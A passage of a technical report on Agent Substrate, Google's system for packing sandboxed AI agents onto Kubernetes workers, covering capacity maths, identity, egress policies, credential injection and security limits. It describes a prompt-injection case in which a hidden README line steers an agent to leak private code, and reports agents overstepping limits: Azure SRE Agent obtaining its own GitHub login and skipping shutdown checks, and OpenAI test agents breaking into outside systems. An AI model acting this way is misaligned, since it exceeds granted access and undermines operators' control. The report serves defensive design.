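An operator can estimate a realistic density without trusting any of these figures. Suppose there are 250 actors, each worker can host one active actor, and each actor is active for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others. The number of active actors at a given moment, *K*, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

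Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* actors from 250. The operator wants the smallest number of workers *w* for which P(K > w) is at most 1%, so that demand exceeds supply no more than 1% of the time.

| Share of time active | Average number active | Workers needed | Actors per worker | How often 8 workers are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 11 | 23 | 93% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 21 | 12 | 12% |
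| 10% | 25 | 37 | 7 | Less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 50 | 65 | 4 | Practically never |

Eight workers are nearly enough if each actor is active about 2% of the time, or roughly ten minutes in an eight-hour day. At 5%, an average of 12.5 actors need a worker at any moment. The router can hold requests during a brief shortage, but eight workers would never catch up at that load.

Google's estimate of idle time matches the 5% and 10% rows, which give 12 and 7 actors per worker. The website's claim of tenfold density falls between the two, so it is believable for agents as idle as Google describes, provided that each would otherwise have had a pod as large as a worker. The demonstration's ratio of 31 is too high to be believable for the same agents.

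If workers in version 1.0 can host several actors, the table gives the number of slots for active actors, and the operator needs fewer but larger pods. The active actors still need the same amount of processor time and memory.

#### When agents wake together

The calculation assumes that agents wake independently, but real agents often wake at the same time because people start work at nine and scheduled jobs run on the hour. If activity averages 5% over the day but reaches 20% in the busiest hour, the operator needs 65 workers for that hour instead of 21.

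Agents also start other agents. Suppose the 250 actors form 25 teams of ten, and the members of each team resume and suspend together. Each actor is still active 5% of the time, but the operator now needs 40 workers, enough for four teams. The number of actors per worker falls from 12 to about 6.

An operator can add workers automatically when demand rises, and the project includes a demonstration of this. But each new worker is a new pod, so it has the start-up delay that Agent Substrate was designed to avoid, and there may be no free machine to run it on. To handle sudden bursts of demand, the operator has to keep spare workers running or let requests wait.

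#### When switching is slow

An actor also occupies its worker while Agent Substrate restores and saves it. If restoring and saving take half a second each, an agent that works for 10 seconds out of every 200 occupies a worker for 11 seconds, and 250 such agents need 23 workers. With the times in the June script, 5 seconds to restore and 1.2 to save, each agent occupies a worker for 16.2 seconds, and the same 250 agents need 31 workers.

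Switching takes up a larger share of a worker's time when agents work in short bursts. An agent that works for 1 second out of every 20 is also active 5% of the time. With the 6.2-second switching time from the June demonstration, it would occupy a worker for 7.2 seconds out of every 20, and 250 such agents would keep 90 workers busy on average, or fewer than three agents per worker. Tasks in that demonstration lasted 3 to 6 seconds, so a worker that changed agents after every task would have spent more than half its time switching.

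Actors on the same machine share its network connection, so large snapshots take longer to load when several actors wake at once. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 1.7 seconds to transfer an uncompressed 2 GiB snapshot. If ten actors with snapshots of that size wake together, the transfers take at least 17 seconds in total. Compression reduces this time, and background loading may let some agents start earlier, but the workers stay occupied while the data arrives. An operator can reduce these delays by saving only files for agents that don't need their memory restored, and by keeping an agent running for a while after each turn in case another request follows.

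### From the first release to version 1.0

The project published its first version, 0.0.0, on 19 May 2026, the day before Google announced it. The README said the software was in "VERY early development" and unfit for production, and that its interfaces would almost certainly change. The release already included the demonstration with 250 actors on 8 pods.

kagent's guide, written for Agent Substrate 0.0.8, tells readers not to install 0.0.9 without a matching version of kagent, because the new release changed the messages that the two programs exchange. The guide also warns that saving gVisor actors often failed under Docker Desktop on Mac and Windows computers, and that a test cluster could stop working after about a day, when its security certificates expired.

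By August, the README's warning had lost the word "VERY" but was otherwise unchanged, according to a version in a developer's copy of the code. The project had added support for microVMs, and when all workers were busy, the router could hold requests instead of returning an error, as it had before. On 3 September, Fajobi listed control-plane reliability, network isolation between actors, storage design and the automatic addition of workers among the areas still under development.

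Version 1.0 followed on 5 November, less than six months after the first release. Google attributes it to rapid work on core features and on making the interfaces stable. Developers can normally build on the interfaces of a 1.0 release without expecting them to break. The version number is weaker evidence of how the software behaves under heavy use, which takes time to find out.

Some important parts of Agent Substrate had very little time to mature. In early September, support for PostgreSQL was experimental and Redis was the default. By 19 November, Baeke described PostgreSQL as the database that held every actor's record. If that database loses a record, the snapshot may survive, but Agent Substrate can no longer match it to its agent. Operators who adopt version 1.0 should therefore back up the database as carefully as the snapshots and test whether they can restore the two together.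 Baeke, who doesn't use Agent Substrate in production, thinks it is a bit early for most of his customers.

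## How Agent Substrate limits what an agent can reach

gVisor leaves it to the operator to limit which servers an agent can contact. Agent Substrate adds controls for this outside the sandbox. It gives each actor an identity, blocks network traffic that no policy allows, and adds passwords or keys to approved requests after they have left the actor. Agent Substrate's website describes the result as an agent with "an identity, but no credentials, no open network".

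### An identity that moves with the actor

Kubernetes can already give each pod an identity, but many actors pass through the same worker pod. *What 'is' Agent Identity?*, a post from Solo.io, points out that a worker's certificate shows only that a request came from the worker pool. An operator who wants to cut off one misbehaving agent, or find out which one deleted a file, needs each actor to have its own identity that stays the same when it resumes on another worker.

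Agent Substrate therefore issues each actor a short-lived X.509 certificate, the type that websites use to prove who they are. The certificate follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. For services that expect a token instead, Agent Substrate can add a JWT, a short signed statement of identity, to the outgoing request. A thief could use a copied certificate only until it expired, though the website doesn't give its lifetime. A service has to be set up to trust these identities, and many accept only a password or key of their own, so the website's claim that the identities work with every cloud provider and external service is too broad.

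The Solo.io post distinguishes the identity of a template from that of a single actor. Operators can write rules about a template before any of its actors exist, and can use an actor's own identity to work out afterwards which agent did what. The post also proposes that an actor working for a particular user should have only the permissions that both its template and that user's instructions allow. A user could then never gain access by using an agent with broader permissions. This is a principle for designers, and the post doesn't claim that Agent Substrate enforces it.

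### No traffic without a policy

A new actor has no network access in either direction. According to the website, outside callers must prove their identity at the router before a request reaches an actor. Actors cannot reach the control plane or contact one another directly. An outgoing connection fails unless an egress policy allows it. Two actors could still influence each other through a service that both are allowed to use, as the three agents in Perot and Chen's chat room could.

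The most detailed public example of an egress policy is a prototype from early June. *Egress with agw* (Polshakova, 2026), a draft by a Solo.io developer, puts the policy in the actor's template. The policy let the small counting program from the project's demonstration contact only the cluster's DNS server, which turns names into numeric addresses, and example.com on the two standard web ports. In Polshakova's test, a request to example.com succeeded and one to Google timed out.

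The test's log shows that the software looked up example.com and recorded two IP addresses, so it probably filtered traffic by address. Hosting companies often serve many websites from one address, so this kind of filter may let an agent reach sites that nobody approved. The DNS rule could also let an agent leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up. If the cluster's DNS server passes those lookups on, an attacker who runs the DNS server for the domain receives the data. Version 1.0, released five months later, may handle both cases differently. An operator can check by trying them from inside an actor.

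### A key the agent never holds

*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) begins with where a key is when an agent makes a call. The key is often in a settings file inside the sandbox, as PicoClaw's GitHub key is, and any program the agent runs can read it there. The operator can use keys that expire quickly, but a thief can still use a stolen key until it expires.

Credential injection avoids this by keeping the key outside. The agent sends its request without a key, and a gateway adds the key on the way out. Posta describes how agentgateway, which Solo.io built for agent traffic, does this. In Agent Substrate, the gateway takes keys from a secret store that the operator chooses. In an interview reported in *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026), Google engineer Benjamin Elder said, "Don't let the agent touch the credentials." Cloudflare also offers credential injection for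 its own sandboxes. In its example, the proxy adds the key for a private code-hosting server only to requests for that server's domain.

### One call to a code-hosting service

Suppose the coding agent has corrected its diagram and wants to upload the change. Before the agent starts, the operator has put a key for the code-hosting service in the secret store and written a policy that allows the service. The website's description and Elder's account together give this sequence:

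| Step | Who carries it out | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs an upload command that contains no real key | A program in the actor | Its own command |
| The request leaves the sandbox, and the gateway establishes which actor sent it | Gateway, using the identity that Agent Substrate issued | Nothing |
| The gateway compares the destination with the egress policy | Gateway | An error or a timeout if no rule allows it |
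| The gateway fetches the key and adds it to the request | Gateway and secret store | Nothing |
| The service checks the key and accepts the change | Code-hosting service | Nothing |
| The reply returns to the actor | Gateway | The service's reply |

The gateway can add a key only to a request it can read, but programs normally encrypt web requests all the way to the server. The gateway must therefore either end the agent's encrypted connection and open its own to the service, or receive the request unencrypted. In both cases it handles the unencrypted traffic and has access to the keys of every actor it serves. An attacker who took over the gateway would gain far more than one who took over a single agent, so operators should update it at least as promptly as gVisor.

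The code-hosting service identifies users by key, so if fifty actors use the same key, the service's records will show them as one user. The operator will need the gateway's records to tell them apart.

### Misuse of an approved service

These controls work well against a tampered package that looks for keys. The package won't find keys in any of the actor's files, and it can't send anything else it finds to a server that the policy doesn't list.

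They work less well when someone has misled the agent. Suppose an attacker hides a sentence in the project's README telling the agent to copy the company's private code into a public project on the same code-hosting service. The destination is on the list, so the gateway adds the key to this request just as it does for the diagram, and the service accepts the request because the key is valid. The attacker can then download the code without having the key.

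OpenClaw's documentation describes the same limit for its own proxy, which also replaces placeholders with real keys. The proxy does not prevent misuse of an authorized service. An authorized service may also reveal the key to the agent by including it in a reply, for example on a test page that repeats whatever it received.

The hidden text could also include a key to the attacker's own account on the same service. The agent could then upload private files to that account, and a policy that checks only the destination would allow it. To prevent this, the gateway would have to remove any key the agent supplied. The website describes the gateway adding keys but doesn't mention removing them.

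### How fine the rules are

However, a policy could restrict operations as well as destinations. An agent that only reviews code could be allowed only to read one project. The hidden instruction would then fail because the agent could not create a public project.

The rules in Polshakova's prototype could specify only a host name or a block of addresses, a port, and a protocol. The website mentions egress policies and "authorized outbound calls" but doesn't describe any finer rules in version 1.0. Elder said that the operator can make a decision outside the sandbox when an agent "requests to do something", which could allow for finer rules, but he gave no example. On this evidence, an operator should assume that Agent Substrate's policies can allow or block access to a server, but can't allow downloads from it while blocking uploads to it.

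Other systems allow more specific rules. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?* (2026) describes rules in the company's NemoClaw software that specify the host, the port, the program making the request, the type of web request, and the path on the server. Reading a page and submitting data are usually different types of request, and each project on a code-hosting service usually has its own path. A rule can therefore allow an agent to read from one project and block everything else.

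Some requests need a gateway that reads more than the web address. Agents often call tools through MCP, a common protocol that puts the tool's name inside the message. *Agent Substrate's Networking Layer is Built on Envoy*, another Solo.io post, argued that the first release delivered such messages to the right actor without interpreting them, so it could not distinguish a request to read a file from a request to run a command. The post's example adds agentgateway with rules that let "researcher" agents read files and let "executor" agents write files or run commands only after approval. Solo.io has an interest in promoting its own gateway, and the post predates version 1.0, but the technical point is sound because a gateway has to identify an operation to restrict it.

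Operators can also limit what the key allows. Some code-hosting services issue keys that work for only one project or only for reading. The service enforces these limits, so they hold no matter how coarse the gateway's rules are.

Even very narrow rules allow some misuse. A coding agent has to upload code to be useful, and if a rule lets it upload to one branch of one project, it can upload a harmful change there. A person or another program has to examine the change before anyone runs it.

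### Secrets in a saved agent

Suspending an agent adds risks that an ordinary sandbox doesn't have, because a snapshot that includes memory saves whatever the agent's programs had stored there. A password that would have disappeared when the container stopped may remain in storage for months.

Agent Substrate keeps the keys that the gateway adds out of the actor, so they never enter a snapshot. Other sensitive data can still enter one, such as a password that a user types into the conversation, a key that the agent finds in a project's files, or the customer records it was analyzing. Golden snapshots need particular care, because a secret in memory when Agent Substrate made one would be in every actor copied from it.

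Access to the storage therefore matters as much as access to the agent. Polshakova's test saved its golden snapshot in a demonstration folder in a Google storage area called "ate-snapshots". Anyone who could read such a folder could search the agents' memory for secrets without breaking a sandbox, and anyone who could change its contents might alter an agent before it resumed. Neither the website's front page nor the project's August README describes how Agent Substrate encrypts snapshots, checks them for tampering or deletes them. Operators should at least restrict who can read and write the storage and, for agents that don't need their memory, save only files.

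### Data left on a worker

An agent must not be able to read files that another company's agent left on the same worker. According to the website, Agent Substrate clears a worker's local state between runs. Each actor also gets its own sandbox, so leftover data outside that sandbox would normally be out of reach.

The website doesn't explain what the scrubbing removes or whether anyone has tested it. The scrubbing can't remove everything from the machine, since a paused actor's snapshot must stay on the local disk until the actor resumes. An attacker who escaped onto the host might find the saved memory of several other agents there. Where customers don't trust one another, the operator can avoid this by fully suspending agents instead of pausing them, although they will resume more slowly.

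### Permissions revoked while an agent slept

The security company ArmorIQ warns that a suspended agent could resume with a record of permission that its user has since withdrawn. This could happen if a user authorizes a job, Agent Substrate saves the agent partway through, and the user withdraws permission before the agent resumes. Restoring the snapshot returns the agent's memory exactly as it was, including any record that it is allowed to continue. A microVM snapshot also includes the kernel's memory, so restoring it could bring back a permission that the kernel itself was enforcing.

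ArmorIQ proposes to store each job's current permissions outside the snapshot and check them before the actor resumes. The actor cannot resume with the snapshot's permissions if they are older than the current ones. ArmorIQ was still building this system on Agent Substrate when it published the post, and had not yet demonstrated it.

Agent Substrate has no announced check of this kind, but its design already removes much of the danger. The gateway holds the keys and applies the policy when the agent makes a request, so an operator can stop the agent by deleting a rule there, whatever the agent's memory contains. The actor's old certificate will also have expired if the actor was suspended for long enough. ArmorIQ's own design is more vulnerable because it enforces permissions in the microVM's kernel, which is part of the snapshot.

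Some permissions never pass through the gateway. An agent that loaded a confidential file before the user withdrew access still has the contents in memory when it wakes. It may also remember that a person approved an action and go ahead without asking again. An operator who needs to cut off access completely should delete the actor and its snapshots as well as the rule.

### The threat model

A threat model records what developers want to protect, from whom, and which parts of a system they trust. Agent Substrate had none when Google first presented it. Michael Taufen, with Vikas Kumar and Oleg Mitrofanov, shared a first version with the project's mailing list on 18 June (Taufen, 2026, *Substrate Threat Model*). They wanted the community to agree on what security to expect from Agent Substrate, and then to use the document to guide design, review and testing. They kept it general because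 the software was changing quickly.

Taufen called it a first pass and wrote that the three had probably missed important things, "Maybe even really big things!" At first only members of the mailing list could open it, though anyone could join the list. By August the README linked to a threat model covering "Trust boundaries, assumptions, and known risks", but the README doesn't list them.

Agent Substrate's published design has at least four trust boundaries, places where a less trusted part meets a more trusted one:

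| Boundary | What protects it | What an attacker could gain by crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Between an actor and its machine | gVisor or a microVM | Access to other actors and paused snapshots on the machine |
| Between an actor and outside services | Gateway and egress policy | Contact with any server and possibly the gateway's keys |
| Between outside callers and an actor | Router | The ability to give the agent instructions |
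| Between Agent Substrate's own components | Encrypted connections with certificates on both sides | The ability to redirect or start actors |

The controls were still changing when the threat model appeared. In July, developers from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Solo.io and other organizations met for two days in Kirkland and discussed subjects including outgoing traffic, identity and policy boundaries (Berkovich, 2026, *Thank You for Attending the Agent Substrate Community Summit July 2026!*). In early September, two months before version 1.0, Fajobi still counted network isolation between actors as unfinished. The parts of Agent Substrate that restrict an agent's access are therefore among its newest, and operators have had little time to find flaws in them.

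### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's engineers reached a similar design after running Azure SRE Agent for a year. The agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, so it needs access to machines that customers depend on. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led the team to rebuild the agent.

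In the first incident, an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code to learn how the login process worked, asked a researcher to complete a login, and saved the new tokens to its file system. In another, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free online text-recognition service, much as OpenClaw had uploaded Perot and Chen's screenshot. It also found a customer's secret in a code repository, repeated it in its write-up of the investigation, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. In the last incident, the agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one where shutting down had been safe.

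Agent Substrate's published controls would have dealt with only some of this:

| Incident | Likely effect of Agent Substrate's controls |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained its own GitHub login | Uncertain. GitHub would be an approved server, so a rule based only on the destination would let the login through |
| The agent uploaded a screenshot | Blocked, unless the operator had approved the text-recognition service |
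| The agent memorized a customer's secret | None. The secret arrived as part of the data the agent had asked for |
| The agent shut down a virtual machine without finishing its checks | None, if the agent had permission to shut machines down |

The first incident also shows why it matters where the agent program runs. At Microsoft, the program that controlled the agent was on the same file system as the code the model wrote, so the agent could read the program. Mehta and Agarwal's team kept only the model's code and tools in a microVM and moved the controlling program outside it. Agent Substrate supports this arrangement but also lets operators put the whole agent in one actor, which is simpler but exposes the controlling program to the agent again.

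Microsoft's credential injection is stricter than anything Agent Substrate has published. A tool in the microVM receives a meaningless placeholder instead of a key. The placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation, and the proxy checks all of this before exchanging it for a short-lived key. A placeholder for uploading to one GitHub project does not work for another. If Agent Substrate's gateway had applied the same rules, the hidden instruction to publish private code would have failed, unless creating a public project was an approved operation.

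Secrets that arrive as data need a different remedy because they bypass the exchange of placeholders for keys. Mehta and Agarwal's team was testing a filter that removes recognizable secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it. Agent Substrate's announced features include no comparable filter, although an operator could add one to the agent program.

In August, Microsoft still relied on people to stop actions that were permitted but wrong. The agent could read freely, but it needed human approval for every change and could not delete anything. The team was building a separate guard to judge each action by what it does, what it affects, and how good the evidence for it is, so that low-risk actions could go ahead without approval. Mehta and Agarwal describe this as the least settled part of their design.

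They also restrict the agent's tools, memory and keys according to the user's role. Several people with different rights share one Azure SRE Agent, so a junior user might otherwise teach it something that later affects an administrator's session. Agent Substrate can avoid shared memory by giving each user a separate actor, but the gateway still needs data linking each actor to its user. Operators have to supply that data themselves unless Agent Substrate adopts something like the rule Solo.io proposed.

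Mehta and Agarwal describe their own employer's product and give no figures for how often the new controls stopped the agent. But they report failures openly, including some after the rebuild. In one, the agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different tool that bypassed the check. In another, an MCP server could expand what it did after the team had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. Agent Substrate's operators could face both problems, because a gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it and a service can change after it is approved.

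## Agent Sandbox, kagent and Google's paid services

An operator can run agents in gVisor without Agent Substrate by using Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project that gives each agent its own pod. Google introduced Agent Sandbox in November 2025, half a year before Agent Substrate. Agent Sandbox is often the simpler choice for a small number of agents.

### How Agent Sandbox works

Developers can add new types of record to Kubernetes, together with a controller, a program that acts on them. Agent Sandbox adds four types, which Kubernetes describes in the project's documentation:

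| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Describes one pod with a fixed network name and, optionally, storage that survives restarts |
| SandboxTemplate | Holds the settings that many sandboxes share |
| SandboxClaim | Requests a sandbox made from a template |
| SandboxWarmPool | Keeps a set of pods running in advance |

Suppose a company offers a coding agent to its programmers. Its administrators write a template that names the agent program and selects gVisor, and they set up a pool of 20 ready pods. When a programmer opens a session, the company's software files a claim, and the controller assigns a pod from the pool instead of starting a new one. The claim doesn't have to specify gVisor because the template already does. The programmer's files stay in the sandbox's storage, and the agent keeps its network name, so other programs can still find it the next day.

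The controller can pause an idle sandbox to free processor time and memory, and resume it when a connection arrives. It can also delete a sandbox after a set period. Administrators could previously build much of this by hand from separate Kubernetes parts. Their usual access rules, network policies and quotas still apply because each agent runs in an ordinary pod.

### Google's figures for ready pods

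Royal and Hockin write that on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, a pool can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. Without a pool, they write, starting a new sandbox for each request adds seconds of delay. They don't give the size of the pool or say how long it kept up this rate.

The duration matters because the controller has to replace the pods it assigns. At 300 a second, a pool of 1,000 pods would be empty in a little over three seconds without replacements. To keep up, the controller would need 18,000 new pods a minute, enough by Google's account to overwhelm the Kubernetes control plane. The figure is therefore probably for short bursts, unless GKE's control plane can handle far more than an ordinary one.

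GKE can refill the pool from suspended virtual machines, which Royal and Hockin say cost a fraction as much as running ones. An operator without a similar feature has to keep more pods running or accept slower starts at busy times.

The 200-millisecond figure is also for a different task from Agent Substrate's half-second resume. A pod from the pool is a fresh copy of the template, whereas Agent Substrate restores an existing session, with its memory if necessary. Royal and Hockin say only that GKE's version of Agent Sandbox takes "seconds" to restore a suspended agent.

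### When one pod per agent is simpler

In *Google retools Kubernetes for agentic workloads* (Faye, 2026), Jago Macleod, a director of engineering at Google Cloud, calls filling a cluster with as many pods as possible the "naive implementation" because it runs into the limits of the Kubernetes API. A company with a dozen agents is far below those limits and might even run more pods if it used Agent Substrate.

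The installation guide for kagent, a CNCF project, shows why. On a small test cluster, version 0.0.6 of Agent Substrate needed at least 11 pods before the first worker: four for its own components, six for its database and one for storing snapshots. Suppose each agent is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, and the operator accepts a shortage of workers no more than 1% of the time. The totals are then:

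| Agents | Workers needed | Pods with Agent Substrate | Pods with one per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| 14 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 250 | 21 | 32 | 250 |

These totals are only a rough guide, since the pods differ in size, larger clusters need more pods, and version 1.0 uses a different database. But they suggest that Agent Substrate saves little for fewer than a few dozen agents, while adding a database and a snapshot store to maintain.

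One pod per agent also suits agents that are busy most of the day, because they leave little idle time to share. It suits programs that must work in the background or keep connections open, too. Agent Substrate is more useful for hundreds of mostly idle agents whose users expect a quick answer.

Allan Naim, a director of product management at Google Cloud, claims that Agent Substrate cuts costs tenfold compared with dedicated virtual machines and containers (Stevens, 2026, *Distributed training and inference*). That is plausible if agents are idle 90 to 95% of the time and would otherwise be kept running all day. Naim doesn't describe the agents or say what the costs include. An operator who already pauses idle agents with Agent Sandbox would save less, because pausing them already removes much of the waste.

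### How the two projects fit together

The kagent guide installs Agent Substrate on a plain cluster without Agent Sandbox, and Agent Substrate's workers start gVisor or a microVM themselves. The two projects are therefore alternatives for any one agent, though two descriptions of them could suggest that an operator needs both. *How Google Agent Substrate Works*, a post from Solo.io, calls Agent Sandbox the isolation layer and Agent Substrate the scheduling layer. Royal and Hockin wrote in May that Agent Substrate took its secure runtime and snapshots from Agent Sandbox and added a smaller control plane.

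Agent Sandbox and Agent Substrate remained separate after the donation. Agent Sandbox was not among the three projects Google donated because it already belonged to Kubernetes, where a group responsible for applications oversees it. Lin Sun of Solo.io wrote on the CNCF blog in July that Agent Substrate belonged to no foundation. Agent Substrate has since joined the CNCF, which also hosts Kubernetes, as a separate project.

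Agent Sandbox has support outside Google. In July, Red Hat (2026) published a design for running agents on open interfaces, and the design uses Agent Sandbox's interface for isolation. A company that follows it could change the software behind an interface without rewriting its agents. Royal and Hockin name LangChain and Lovable among Google's customers, and report that the number of sandboxes on GKE grew more than sixteenfold in less than five months. They don't give the starting number, which may have been small because the product was new.

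### Solo.io's earlier system

Solo.io built its own way to suspend and resume agents in the version of kagent it sells to companies. *Agent Substrate Can Power Agents on Kubernetes with kagent* describes a control plane that ran beside the Kubernetes one and packed many agents into a single pod. This control plane could also work on virtual machines without Kubernetes. All traffic leaving an agent went through Solo.io's gateway.

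Customers could isolate an agent with a Firecracker microVM or a lighter option. The lighter option combined Bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the machine, with two Linux features that limit the files it can open and the system calls it can make. Solo.io reports that an agent resumed in 50 milliseconds with the lighter option and 200 milliseconds with the microVM.

The faster option gives weaker protection because the agent's program still makes permitted system calls directly to the host's kernel. Solo.io doesn't say how much memory the agents used or where it kept their snapshots, and both strongly affect resume times. Operators also can't expect the same times from Agent Substrate 1.0, which uses gVisor or Cloud Hypervisor.

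Solo.io was about to release its system as open source when it learned that Google was working on something very similar, and it decided to contribute to Google's project instead. The two companies arrived at nearly the same design separately, which is some evidence that the design is sensible. Solo.io's decision also left operators with one open project when they might have had two to compare.

Faye reports that Google's customers also wanted to avoid duplication. Some teams had built their own control planes to handle agents. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google Cloud, said customers who had spent a decade making Kubernetes the basis of their computing did not want agents to split it up.

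### Six agents on one worker

Sun gives a small example of what kagent gained from Agent Substrate. She ran six agents, each with different skills and its own template, on a single worker pod. With one pod per agent, she would have needed six pods.

Her condition was that the agents did not run at the same time, and that is stricter than it may sound. If each agent is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the other five is running when a request arrives is:

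1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

Nearly one request in four would then have to wait or, in early versions of Agent Substrate, fail. A second worker cuts the share to about 2%. Running six agents on two pods is still a good saving, and Sun recommends adding workers when agents overlap.

### The limits of the kagent integration

The accounts of kagent come from interested parties. Solo.io sells it and employs Sun, and kagent's developers wrote the guides. Still, the documentation openly describes what the integration could not do before version 1.0 of Agent Substrate.

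The most important limit affected agent harnesses, complete agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes. According to kagent's installation guide, a long-lived harness took a worker when its user first connected and kept it, although Solo.io's announcement listed harnesses among the agents that would benefit from quick suspending and resuming. The guide calls for at least one more worker than the number of active harnesses. Ten active OpenClaw agents would therefore need at least eleven workers, compared with ten pods if each agent had its own.

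The savings came from declarative agents, which Agent Substrate suspended after each request. Users describe these agents in a settings file instead of writing a program. The agents had to use kagent's Go version because the integration did not support the Python version of ADK, a toolkit for building agents. Teams with existing declarative agents in Python would have had to change them or leave them in ordinary pods.

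Versions of kagent before 0.9.7 ignored the installation settings for Agent Substrate and started without it, giving no warning. The guide's example turns on the "ateApiInsecure" option for the connection to Agent Substrate's control plane. That may be acceptable on a laptop, but operators should find out what the option disables before copying it to a shared cluster.

### What only Google's customers get

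Google sells managed versions of both projects on GKE. *Google Cloud donates three AI projects to CNCF Sandbox* (MacAndrew, 2026) says that the managed Agent Substrate is meant for production use, while the open code runs on any Kubernetes cluster.

| | Open code | Only from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox | Templates, claims, ready pods and pausing | Pod Snapshots, and suspended virtual machines that refill the pool |
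| gVisor | The application kernel and its tools | Google's modified Linux kernel, and gVisor as a managed part of GKE |
| Agent Substrate | Suspending and resuming, routing, identities and network controls | A service that Google runs |
| Agent Compute Engine | Only some components, such as Cloud Hypervisor | The service itself |

Pod Snapshots save a running pod so that it can resume later. TechInformed reported in 2025 that they were available only on GKE, worked with both CPUs and GPUs, and cut start times from minutes to seconds. The open version of Agent Sandbox can also pause an agent, but its documentation lists only installed packages, files and work in progress as surviving the pause, so operators should not assume that the memory of running programs is saved.

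Agent Substrate's open code does save memory, so it gives operators on other clouds an alternative to one of GKE's most useful features for agents. However, they have to move their agents to Agent Substrate to use it.

Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists two costs: a fee for each cluster and the price of the virtual machines. Customers therefore pay for the machines in the pool even when no agent is using them, and an oversized pool can cancel out the savings from pausing agents.

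OpenRL, the third donated project, also runs on a company's own Kubernetes cluster. According to MacAndrew, it coordinates the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training and works with widely used open-source programs such as PyTorch and vLLM. Google has tested it with its Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen.

### Agent Compute Engine

Two weeks before announcing the donation, Google described another service for agents, which it did not donate. In *Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, Google engineers Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) write that existing kinds of computing service could not run hundreds of millions of agents. Google has a commercial interest in this claim because it wants to sell the new service.

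The service gives every agent session its own microVM, with a separate kernel, a disk and full administrator rights. Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026), an AI-written summary and so a weak source, adds that Google keeps the program that controls the agent outside the microVM. That program calls the model and sends commands to the microVM, which only carries them out. Microsoft's engineers changed Azure SRE Agent to use the same separation, while Agent Substrate leaves the choice to the operator.

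Google also keeps passwords and keys outside the microVM, and a gateway adds them to requests, according to Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026), another AI-written summary. Because the microVM receives only explicit commands, Google can compare each command with what the microVM then did. For example, a command to run a project's tests should not lead to an upload to an unknown server.

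To save memory, microVMs that start from the same operating system share one copy of it, and each copies only the parts it changes. Google also saves idle microVMs and restores them later, as Agent Substrate does. Both systems use Cloud Hypervisor, but a company can run Agent Substrate itself, while it can only rent Agent Compute Engine.

EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reported in October that Google already used the service for its Gemini work agent and planned to let customers try it in the coming months. Google had not given a date or price. It also had not published startup times or density figures, so customers can't yet compare the service with Agent Substrate.

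Anthony reports that Google is already building on Agent Substrate internally too. But one of Google's best-known agents runs on the service that Google kept for itself, which makes Google's own use weaker evidence for the donated software.

### Running Agent Substrate on another cloud

Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, writes that nothing in Agent Substrate or kagent depends on Google's cloud. kagent's guide supports this with instructions for installing both on a single computer. The database and snapshot store run inside the test cluster, and the software comes from kagent's own collection of packages. The only outside account required is with OpenAI, for the model. But a test on one computer can't show how well agents move between machines.

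For real use on another cloud, an operator needs:

- a recent version of Kubernetes, with enough machines for the workers;
- physical servers or nested virtualisation, if the agents are to run in microVMs;
- a storage service for snapshots that supports Amazon's S3 interface;
- a database for the actors' records;
- a store for passwords and keys, if the gateway is to add them to requests;
- people who install updates to Kubernetes, gVisor and Agent Substrate and who can repair the system when it fails.

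Google's customers pay mainly to avoid the last item. An outside operator also lacks Google's modified kernel and may find gVisor slower.

Pomerium also objects that these tools isolate agents but leave identity to the operator. The certificates in Agent Substrate 1.0 have since addressed part of this objection, but operators still have to link each actor to its user.

Other companies have adopted gVisor much more widely than Agent Substrate. MacAndrew names Snowflake as another outside user of gVisor and reports that Google runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. Google counts more than 100 contributors to Agent Substrate since May, but that figure doesn't measure how many companies depend on it. By late November, no other large cloud provider appeared to sell a managed version of Agent Substrate. A customer who wanted to leave Google could take the agents and the software along, but would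 probably have to run Agent Substrate without a cloud provider's help.

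## Two agent incidents of 2026 and the limits of isolation

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems at least twice. One agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Several hundred others attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI intended neither break-in. The two cases help show which limits matter when an agent is skilled and persistent, and which of those limits gVisor and Agent Substrate provide.

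### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to build a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own container, without internet access. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents could still install software packages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted for all of them.

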